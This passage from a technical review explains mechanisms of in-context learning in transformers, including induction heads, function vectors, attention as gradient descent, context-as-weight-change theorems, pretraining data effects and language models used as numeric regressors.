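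Later experiments confirm that induction heads matter when the pattern lies in the sequence of tokens. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial token sequences. Removing all induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights and severely impaired one with 3 billion, but removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Wang and colleagues trained transformers on strings from randomly generated artificial languages, with a different language in each prompt. The networks developed heads that match the last several tokens instead of only one. Building such heads into language models with 340 million weights lowered their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 6.7%.

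Strict copying can't explain how a model completes the translation prompt from the start of this report, which listed "hello->bonjour" and "thank you->merci" and ended with "goodbye->". At the last arrow, an induction head would copy what followed an earlier arrow, either "bonjour" or "merci". The right answer, "au revoir", isn't in the prompt, so the model has to represent the task and apply it to a new word.

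### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found such representations and moved them from one prompt to another. They used more than 40 simple tasks, including antonyms, capitals of countries and English-to-French translation. For each task, they ran a model on few-shot prompts that it answered correctly and averaged each attention head's output at the last token.

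Todd and colleagues then gave the model prompts with shuffled outputs, so that the pairs no longer showed any rule. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A few heads had a large effect across many tasks. In GPT-J, they selected 10 of the 448 heads. For each task, they added these heads' average outputs together to get a single vector, which they call the task's function vector.

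To test it, they added the vector to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way up the stack of layers. The prompt contained either no examples or shuffled ones. These are average accuracies over six tasks:

| Model | No examples | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
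| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The scores cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. The vector restores more when the prompt contains shuffled examples, presumably because these still show the format and the expected kind of answer.

The vector also works in ordinary prose. GPT-J completed sentences of the form 'The word "x" means' with the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Adding the vector for capitals changed the continuation of "When you think of Netherlands," from tulips and windmills to Amsterdam.

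A function vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out. One piece of evidence is that adding the vector in the late layers, where few computations remain, has little effect. Antonyms are another. If adding the same vector directly turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would return the original word, which is only possible if the vector is zero. The later layers must therefore compute the antonym in response to the function vector.

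The vector does more than make a set of likely answers more probable. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words as the originals. With no examples, the antonym substitute scored 4.8%, against 48.2% for the original. The capitals substitute scored 58.1%, against 83.2%, so favouring the right kind of word helps more on some tasks than on others.

Adding and subtracting these vectors sometimes produces a vector for a new task. To make one for naming the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item, added the vector for naming the first country's capital, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. With the resulting vector and no examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored 60%, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples instead. The same method failed for translating the last item into French,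 scoring 6% compared with 45% for ten examples.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the activations changed the answers. They show that an internal vector can select a task. In the Bayesian account, this vector resembles the result of inferring which task the examples came from. But GPT-J had already learned the capitals and antonyms in pretraining, so the results are much better evidence about how a model recognises a task than about how it learns a new one.

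### Which heads matter for few-shot accuracy

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In each model they identified the 2% of heads that behaved most like induction heads and the 2% that contributed most to function vectors. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. Even so, heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score fairly highly on the other.

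Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads hurt performance more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also hurt performance, but most of that effect came from heads that did both jobs. When the top function-vector heads were left in place, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion weights did about as little harm as disabling heads at random. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

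The apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises because the two papers measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens instead of few-shot accuracy, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues said they chose this measure because it was more general than few-shot learning. Long texts repeat many names and phrases, so copying reduces the loss on later tokens even if it does little to help translate a new word.

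The comparison measures few-shot accuracy, which somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by their attention patterns. They reduced this bias by selecting and testing heads on different tasks, and the gap in large models is wide enough that selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

Induction heads may still be a step towards function vectors. In the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved during training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler mechanism helps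 the model acquire the more complex one. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same overall pattern in three more models, but also found that a model's design changes the balance. When many induction heads were disabled, models that had gained layers during training or that ran the same layers repeatedly lost more few-shot accuracy than a standard model.

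*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected function-vector heads in three Pythia models by how sensitive they were to the labels in the examples, and found that some of them make the correct answer less likely. The heads' combined effect on accuracy can therefore hide opposing effects among them.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

The head-removal experiments show which components matter, but not what calculation turns example pairs into a rule. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for linear functions, a single attention layer can do the same calculation as gradient descent, a standard training method.

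Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network. It measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Take a model with one weight, which predicts y as wx. Its squared error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σi (wxi − yi)²

and the slope of this error is Σi (wxi − yi)xi. With step size η and a starting weight of 0, one step gives

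w1 = 0 − η Σi (0 − yi)xi = η Σi yixi

The updated model's prediction for a query x is then

w1x = η Σi yi(xix)

An attention layer without softmax, known as linear attention, can compute the last expression. Such a layer multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query, then adds the results. This gives the expression when the keys are the example inputs xᵢ, the query is the new input x, and the values are the example outputs yᵢ multiplied by η.

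Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the step size is 0.2 and the query is 3. One step of gradient descent changes the weight from 0 to 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer scores the examples at 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, then outputs 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6 without ever computing that weight. Both predictions match the rule y = 2x, and the attention layer's own weights stay the same.

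The answer is exact only because 0.2 happens to be the ideal step size for these examples. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the layer would output 0.2 × (2×3 + 6×9) = 12 instead of 6. A single step is a crude way to learn, and a fixed step size suits only inputs of a certain scale.

Applying softmax to the scores 3 and 6 would give weights of 5% and 95%, and an output of about 3.9. The output can't reach 6 because softmax makes it a weighted average of 2 and 4. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match gradient descent. A second head can approximately correct the error by subtraction, but the match was still worse than with linear attention.

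This shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They trained one linear attention layer on random linear functions with ten input variables, giving it ten examples of each. On 10,000 new functions, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size, and after rescaling, its weights matched the ones they had derived by hand. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer's predictions and the gradient step's predictions got worse in the same way, which is good evidence that both were doing the same calculation. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that, for one such layer and random linear data, the weights with the lowest possible training loss implement exactly this gradient step.

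A network with five linear attention layers outperformed five steps of plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. Adding an MLP before the attention layer extends the method to curved functions such as sine waves, because the MLP can turn the input into features for which a linear rule is enough.

The basic derivation puts each example's input and output in the same token, but in a real prompt they are in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer network learned to combine neighbouring tokens in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second. The induction-head circuit begins similarly, by copying information from one token to the next.

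None of this shows that a language model uses gradient descent to translate "goodbye". Von Oswald and colleagues restrict their findings to small transformers trained on simple regression problems, mostly linear ones, and expect the findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Gradient descent is a natural way to solve such problems, and the training data affect which mechanism a network develops. Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers' predictions on artificial languages resembled those of a method that counts which tokens tend to follow short sequences.

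### The context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that a context has the same effect on a transformer block as a particular change to the weights of its MLP. They derived this without assuming anything about the task or how attention works.

Let A(x) be the attention output at the query when there is no context, and let d be the change that the context makes to it. With the context, the MLP receives A(x) + d. If its first weight matrix is W, it begins by computing

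W(A(x) + d) = WA(x) + Wd

To get the same result without the context, we need to add a matrix M to W such that MA(x) = Wd. One solution is

M = (Wd)A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

Here A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row, and |A(x)|² is its squared length, which equals A(x)ᵀA(x). Multiplying M by A(x) therefore cancels the denominator and leaves Wd. The rest of the MLP receives the same numbers in both cases, so its output is the same. This holds whenever A(x) is not zero.

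Suppose W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], A(x) = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the context, the MLP receives (1, 1), which W maps to (3, 1). To remove the context but keep this output, we add a matrix M to W. Multiplying the column Wd = (2, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives M = [[2, 0], [1, 0]], so the new matrix is W + M = [[3, 2], [1, 1]]. Without the context, the MLP receives (1, 0), which the new matrix also maps to (3, 1).

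The change has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Other changes would work too. In the example, the second column of M could contain any numbers, because the second entry of A(x) is zero. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest change that works, which does not alter W's effect on any vector perpendicular to A(x).

Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit because the model never computes M. Its ordinary calculation with the context gives the same output as a different calculation that it never performs.

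The change is also specific to one query. Suppose another query has A(x) = (0, 1), and the context again adds (0, 1). The correct result is W(0, 2) = (4, 2), but the matrix W + M from the first query gives (2, 1), the same result W gives without any context. A change that captured a rule would also work for the new query. Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for a single fixed change that approximates the separate changes for up to 100 queries. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, this single change became more accurate on new queries as they used more queries to construct it.

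Dherin and colleagues also describe the process as a form of gradient descent. Adding the context one token at a time produces a series of weight matrices, and they write each change as a gradient step on a loss that differs at every step. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any series of matrices can be written that way. For any change G, one can define a loss whose gradient gives a step of G.

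The paper acknowledges this and offers three replies. First, each step has a definite meaning, since it measures how much one more token alters the attention output. Second, in linear attention with suitably chosen weights, the steps add up to the ordinary gradient step that von Oswald and colleagues derived. Third, in an experiment on linear regression, the implicit changes in a trained transformer reduced the test error at a similar rate to fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions.

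The experiment is the most informative of these, but its result is evidence about one kind of trained network and doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. If the context leads the model to a wrong answer, some weight change reproduces that answer. The theorem also applies to recurrent layers, but when Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the implicit weight changes did not stabilize as the context grew. The theorem therefore can't explain why some networks learn well in context and others don't.

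### From one block to Gemma 3

Real transformer blocks pass the attention output through the MLP and also add it directly to the block's final result. The simple derivation leaves out this second path, so a change to W accounts for only part of the context's effect. Dherin and colleagues account for the rest by adding d to the fixed bias vector that the block adds at the end. They compare this to function vectors, which are also added to the hidden state. Unlike a function vector, which is an average over many prompts, d depends on the particular query.

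Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the identity to every token position and to blocks that rescale their activations before each part, as most modern transformers do. They confirmed it in a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

Many current models have no bias to change. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for Gemma, Google's family of open models. The MLP in a Gemma block has two input matrices, and each needs its own rank-one change. A third change, to a vector that scales the MLP's output, accounts for the part of the context's effect that bypasses the MLP. Goldwaser and colleagues derived similar changes for other designs, including Llama, Falcon and mixture-of-experts models, which send each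 token through only some of their MLPs.

The method extends to a whole model one layer at a time, starting from the first. Once the changed first layer gives the same output as the original did with the context, the second layer receives the same input as it did in the original model, and the same calculation gives its change. The method requires first running the original model on the full prompt to record what each layer should produce, so it doesn't avoid the work of processing the context.

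In their main test, the researchers prompted the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 to write a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. At every step, they calculated new weights that absorbed the prompt and all the words generated so far, then checked whether the altered model would produce the same next token without that text as input. With 32-bit numbers, it always did. With a less precise 16-bit format, agreement fell to 87.5% because the method sometimes divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the calculation brought agreement back to 100%. The method also worked on the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 with an image in the prompt.

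Because the equivalence is a theorem, exact arithmetic should give perfect agreement. The test shows that the formulas are right for a real language model and that rounding errors are manageable. It provides little evidence about learning from examples, because the prompt about Mars contains an instruction but no examples, and the formulas would work equally well on meaningless text.

Goldwaser and colleagues argue that the weight changes are more than algebraic rearrangement because they too can be written as gradient steps. This argument is weak because, as Dherin and colleagues had already pointed out, any series of changes can be written this way. In discussing limitations, Goldwaser and colleagues more cautiously note that the weights have to be recalculated for every token, and that the existence of an equivalent weight change does not imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

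## How pretraining sets the range of tasks that can be learned in context

Some networks learn well from examples in the prompt, and others don't. Much of that difference comes from the tasks in the pretraining data.

Theorists describe pretraining tasks with a probability distribution. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) treat each task as a source of input-output pairs and write P for the distribution from which pretraining tasks are drawn. Suppose every task is a line through the origin, y = wx, and the slope w is drawn from a bell curve. A slope of 0.7312 has almost certainly never come up in training, but P could have produced it, so it is a new task of a familiar kind. A sine wave is a new kind of task because P produces only lines through the origin.

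Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error when the test tasks come from a distribution Q that differs from the pretraining distribution P. The limit includes an extra term that depends on the distance between P and Q. This is only the worst case, so a network might still do well on tasks far from those it was trained on. Testing whether it does requires experiments in which researchers control P completely.

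### Learning linear functions from scratch

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers on nothing but numerical examples. In their main experiment, every task was a linear function of 20 variables:

f(x) = w1x1 + ... + w20x20

Each training prompt had its own 20 coefficients and inputs, all drawn from bell curves, and the network had to predict each output from the input-output pairs before it. The network had the same design as GPT-2 but only 9.5 million weights, and it was trained on 32 million different functions.

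Least squares, the standard method for such problems, picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Without noise, 20 examples determine 20 coefficients, so the error of least squares drops to zero. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, the transformer's error on new functions was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

The network can't have been looking up a stored function. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training functions would give an error of about 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 functions, where the best match would give an error of about 0.5. This network was nearly as accurate as the original.

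The same approach worked for other families of functions. After 100 examples from a random decision tree, a transformer trained on such trees had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a popular tree-fitting program. The comparison is a little unfair to XGBoost, because these trees depended only on whether each input was positive or negative, and the transformer could learn that in training. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it was given the signs directly.

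A transformer trained on functions computed by small neural networks could also learn linear functions in context, reaching an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. These networks were of a type that can represent any linear function exactly, so linear functions were an extreme case of the kind of function the transformer was trained on, rather than a new kind of task.

### Shifts that break the learned method

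Garg and colleagues also gave their linear-function network prompts unlike those in its training. Least squares would have zero error in every row of this table:

| Change to the prompt | Error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Each variable keeps one sign across all examples, but not in the query | 0.004 |
| Coefficients three times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs twice as large | 0.043 |
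| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

The network was much more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs than to unfamiliar functions. Tripling the inputs hurt its performance about twenty times as much as tripling the coefficients, even though both changes triple the outputs.

In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) trained transformers on linear functions of ten variables, with inputs centred on zero, then added 2 or 4 to every variable at test time. Adding 4 moves a typical input from about 3 units from the origin to about 13. The transformers got gradually worse under the shift of 2 and could no longer learn in context under the shift of 4. A network's accuracy on familiar prompts did not predict its accuracy on shifted ones.

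The functions in these tests were still linear, so a network that had learned least squares would have worked. These networks had learned an approximation to least squares that holds only for inputs of about the size seen in pretraining. A single step of gradient descent has the same limitation.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, changed the functions instead. They first trained a transformer on two families of linear functions of 20 variables. In half of the prompts all the coefficients mattered, and in the other half only two were non-zero. With 16 examples in the prompt, this network did about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone, so it could identify the family with almost no loss of accuracy.

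The researchers then trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves in one variable. It fitted either one well. But when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were erratic unless one of the two dominated, because it had no method for adding them together.

Performance was better on rare tasks within the training distribution. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and fewer than about 100 in a billion had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. Performance stayed good at moderately rare frequencies but collapsed at extreme ones.

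### How many tasks a network needs

A network could do well on its training tasks by memorising them, so something must push it towards a general method. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that the number of distinct tasks can do this. They trained transformers on a fixed list of M linear functions of eight variables, with noisy outputs, and compared the transformers with two ideal predictors.

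One predictor knows the list. Its estimate of the coefficients is a weighted average of the M stored functions:

ŵ = p1w(1) + ... + pMw(M), where pi is proportional to exp(−Ei / 2σ²)

Here Ei is the total squared error of function i on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor can do better on functions from the list. The other predictor assumes only that the coefficients came from a bell curve. Its estimate is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero:

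ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

The difference shows up on new functions. Suppose there is one variable, the list contains only the slopes −1 and 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prompt comes from a line with slope 3, and its first example is (1, 3). The first predictor puts nearly all its weight on the slope of 1, and its estimate can never exceed 1, however many examples it gets. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 3 / (1 + 0.25) = 2.4 after one example and about 2.8 after four identical ones.

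With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers behaved like the predictor that knows the list, doing very well on those functions and badly on new ones. With more functions, they moved towards ridge regression. Further training on the same functions brought the network closer to the list-based predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, and closer to ridge regression above it.

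The networks above the threshold had a slightly higher error on their training functions than they could have achieved by memorising them. Raventós and colleagues therefore call these networks non-Bayesian, meaning that they don't use the pretraining distribution as their prior. But ridge regression is the Bayesian answer if the prior is a bell curve over all linear functions. The networks behaved as if they had this smoother prior, even though their training functions came from a finite list.

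The threshold number of tasks was lower when training penalised large weights more heavily, and higher when the network was deeper or wider. So a bigger network may need more varied data before it stops memorising.

### Outside the trained range

The new functions in that experiment came from the same normal distribution as the training functions. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left part of the range out of training. They treated the ten coefficients of a linear function as a vector of length 1, so each task was a direction. All the training directions lay within some angle of a central direction, and the hardest tests used directions almost opposite to that one.

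When the training angle was below about 120°, the networks did well on new directions within the training range and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well in all directions, including those outside the training range. With noisy outputs, the transition occurred at about 135°. Similar transitions appeared in a classification task and for functions computed by tiny neural networks.

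On the untrained directions, the transformers outperformed the best Bayesian predictor for the training range, which can't estimate a direction outside that range. But they lost the bias that helps networks trained on a narrow range beat least squares on tasks within it when there are only a few examples.

These networks had seen most of the possible directions. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a central direction. In three dimensions, where Goddard and colleagues found roughly the same threshold, the figure is 75%. The tasks left out of training were also linear functions with the usual inputs. The experiment shows that a network can fill in a missing region of a familiar family of functions, which is very different from learning a sum of a line and a wave. Goddard and colleagues suggest that the kind of shift between training and testing matters as well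 as the variety of the training data.

### Data that favour learning from the prompt

All these researchers trained their networks directly on lists of examples. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked what could lead a network to learn in context when its training doesn't require it. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each.

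Each training sequence contained eight labeled images of characters, then a ninth image for the network to label. A character's label normally stayed the same throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its weights. In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth image's character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy the label from those examples.

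To test for in-context learning, the researchers used two characters that the network had never seen and randomly labelled them 0 and 1. Several properties of the training data improved performance:

- a larger share of bursty sequences
- more characters, from 100 up to 1,600 and then 12,800 with rotated and mirrored versions
- several possible labels per character, with one used consistently within each sequence
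- more variation between drawings of the same character

Most of these changes make stored labels less useful. If there are thousands of characters, each one comes up so rarely that storing its label seldom helps, while copying the label from the context helps in every bursty sequence. As in-context learning improved, the networks generally got worse at recalling labels from their weights.

Language models can both recall what they learned in training and learn from examples in the prompt. Chan and colleagues found that uneven frequencies in the training data made this possible. In many languages, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k, which is known as Zipf's law. When characters in the training data followed this distribution, a single network could recall the labels of common characters and learn new characters in context. Making the distribution more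 uneven than this weakened in-context learning.

The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn in context from these data, although Younger and colleagues' recurrent networks had done so when trained directly on functions. Data of this kind may also affect people similarly. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same kind of rule-learning task, and both responded very similarly to changes in the diversity and redundancy of the examples.

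### Why the ability can fade

Some of the networks that Chan and colleagues trained began by learning in context and later relied more on their weights. Aaditya Singh and several of the same researchers described this shift in 2023. In a 2025 follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that a hybrid strategy replaces in-context learning. The network recalls the label from its weights but also needs that label to appear in the context. This works for familiar characters but not for new ones, because the weights don't contain their labels.

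In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy explain when such a change should happen. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the next state depends only on the current one. In a weather chain, for example, a sunny day might lead to rain 30% of the time. Each training set contained K ten-state chains, and the network had to predict the next state in a sequence generated by one of them.

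The network can predict the next state well in two ways. It can count which states have followed the current one earlier in the prompt, which works for any chain. Or it can work out which of the K training chains produced the prompt and recall that chain's probabilities. Recall needs a shorter prompt but fails on new chains.

Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each method. Counting uses an induction head that averages over every earlier occurrence of the current state. In the recall circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, attention in the second layer averages these codes into one vector, and the final MLP combines this vector with the current state. When the researchers replaced one chain's vector with another's, the network's predictions switched to the second chain. The vector therefore plays a similar role to the function vectors in language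 models.

Which circuit won depended on K:

| Number of training chains | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Learned to recall the chains and never developed the counting circuit |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learned to count, then switched to recall with longer training |
| Above about 7,000 | Learned to count and should keep doing so |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the counting circuit is learned compared with recall. The counting circuit takes about the same amount of training for any K, but recall takes longer to learn when there are more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets most of the further training. Slowing down learning in the counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain it was seeing, which speeds up recall, raised the threshold about tenfold.

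The upper threshold seems to come from limited capacity, because the final MLP can't turn the vector into the right probabilities for so many different chains. Its position is less certain. The figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating a curve, and a different extrapolation, from the share of chains that the networks had memorised, gave about 5,000. Researchers had previously treated speed and capacity as rival explanations, and *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* argued for speed. This evidence suggests that both explanations are right, but at different values of K.

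On this account, fading is a form of overfitting. A network that has switched to recall still uses the prompt, to identify the chain, and it predicts the training chains better than before, but it loses the ability to handle new ones.

### Does in-context learning only select among pretrained abilities?

Some of these results suggest that examples never teach a model anything and only select something it can already do. This argument holds only if pretraining gives the model a fixed set of tasks, the examples do nothing but determine which of these it uses, and no number of examples in the prompt lets it perform a task outside the set.

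Each premise holds in some networks. The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on up to 64 functions behaved as if they had stored those functions. Direct evidence of selection comes from the recall circuit, where swapping the vector changed which chain the network used. The network that could fit lines and waves failed to fit their sum.

But this claim doesn't hold for networks trained on more varied data. Garg and colleagues showed that no single stored function could explain their network's accuracy. The network could still have been blending many stored functions, since a blend can be more accurate than any of its parts. Raventós and colleagues tested this by comparing their transformers with their list-based predictor, which is the best possible blend. Above the threshold, the transformers clearly beat it on new functions. The counting circuit is another counterexample, since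 it takes a new chain's probabilities from the prompt. Among language models, the best evidence is that GPT-6.1-Terra used links between fruits that existed only in its prompt.

Least squares and counting are themselves pretrained abilities that the examples merely trigger, so a defender of the claim could still say that the model only selects. But this makes the claim much weaker, because if using a built-in method counts as selection, every learner only selects. A statistics program, for example, has its line-fitting method built in, yet it still learns the slope from the data.

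The evidence better fits the narrower claim that a network learns its methods in pretraining and can learn the rule from the prompt. Most of the failures were failures of method. The networks had no method for adding a line to a wave, and their approximation to least squares broke down on large inputs. A network that learned a new method from its prompt would be a counterexample, but none of these experiments shows one.

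### From small networks to language models

The exact thresholds almost certainly don't carry over to language models. They depend on the network's size, the training settings and the type of task, and nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large body of text. Yadlowsky and colleagues note that it is unclear even what combining two tasks would mean in natural language. They also tried to train a more language-like version of their network that represented numbers as tokens, but could barely reduce its loss.

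*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) argues that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms, so claims about it that hold in every setting may be impossible. The small experiments support this, since the same basic design recalled a list, counted, or approximated least squares, depending on its training.

The mechanisms are more likely to carry over from small networks to language models. Induction heads appear in both, and function vectors resemble the vector in the recall circuit, although Gibson and colleagues note that researchers have not yet found a full circuit of this kind in a large language model. Ordinary text also has the properties that Chan and colleagues found helpful, including bursts of rare words and words with several meanings.

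It is harder to judge whether fading happens in language models, because it occurred in small networks trained repeatedly on the same limited set of tasks. A language model trained on a broad range of text is probably closer to the case with thousands of chains, where the general method persists. But its training text may also contain some tasks very often and others hardly at all, so it could recall the common ones while still learning rare ones from the prompt, as a small network did in the Zipf experiment.

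## Predicting numbers with general language models

Garg and colleagues trained their transformers only on input-output pairs from linear functions and supplied the numbers directly. A general language model is pretrained on ordinary documents and must process numbers as text. For in-context regression, the prompt lists numerical inputs and outputs, then gives a new input whose output the model must predict.

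This prompt for the rule y = 2x + 1 follows the layout that Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues used in *From Words to Numbers* (2024):

```
Estimate the output. Reply with a number only.

Feature 0: 1.00
Output: 3.00

Feature 0: 4.00
Output: 9.00

Feature 0: 2.50
Output:
```

The right continuation is 6.00. Many curves pass through two points, so to predict this the model needs either more examples or a prior that favours straight lines.

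The model writes its answer one token at a time. GPT-4o splits 0.1875 into "0", ".", "187" and "5", as Liu, Yang and Adomavicius point out in *Robustness is Important* (2025), so it must choose the leading digits first. Pretraining also rewards only the exact next token. If the correct token is "6" and the model gives it a probability of 60%, the loss is the same whether the other 40% goes to "5" or to "9", although 5 is much closer to 6. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) lists this as a known limitation of language models as regressors.

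Researchers usually score the answers by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predictions and the true values. If a model answers 6.2 and 10 when the true values are 6 and 9, its mean absolute error is 0.6. To compare datasets with different units, they use

R² = 1 − Σi (yi − ŷi)² / Σi (yi − ȳ)²

where ŷi is a prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, always answering with that average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

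### Against random forests and gradient boosting

Vacareanu and colleagues gave 12 language models 50 examples from a synthetic dataset and asked them to predict the output for a 51st input, repeating this with 100 random draws per dataset. They also ran standard statistical methods on the same examples with default settings. Two of these methods use decision trees. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random part of the data, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors.

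In one dataset, the output was a linear function of only one of three inputs. Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, compared with 2.26 for GPT-4, 2.58 for gradient boosting and 5.32 for a random forest. Linear regression had an error of 0.12, roughly what rounding the inputs to two decimals would cause by itself, so Claude 3 Opus had almost no room to improve.

Beating tree methods on linear data is less impressive than it sounds, because a tree can only approximate a slope with a staircase. A harder test is Friedman #2, a standard benchmark function:

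y = √(x1² + (x2x3 − 1/(x2x4))²)

Here Claude 3 Opus beat every method except linear regression with squares and products of the inputs added. The table shows average ranks over all the synthetic datasets, where lower is better:

| Method | Linear (6 datasets) | Friedman (3) | New formulas (5) | Neural-network outputs (2) | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with squares and products | 2.5 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
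| Claude 3 Opus | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| Gradient boosting | 24.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| Random forest | 31.5 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3 | 36.7 | 35.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| Average of the example outputs | 48.5 | 43.0 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 41.1 |

Much of Claude 3 Opus's lead over gradient boosting comes from the linear datasets. On the ten non-linear ones, Claude 3 Opus had an average rank of 8.2 and gradient boosting 9.1. The language models did worst on the outputs of randomly initialised neural networks, where Mistral 7B ranked below a baseline that predicts the average of the example outputs.

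The results on five real datasets were also uneven. Claude 3 Opus ranked fourth at predicting house prices but 24th on a medical dataset about liver disorders, where simply predicting the average worked better.

### Regret

Vacareanu and colleagues also asked how quickly the models improve as examples arrive. They borrowed the idea of regret, which compares a learner's total loss with that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. After T predictions, with absolute error as the loss, it is

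R(T) = Σt |yt − ŷt| − Σt |yt − f\*(xt)|

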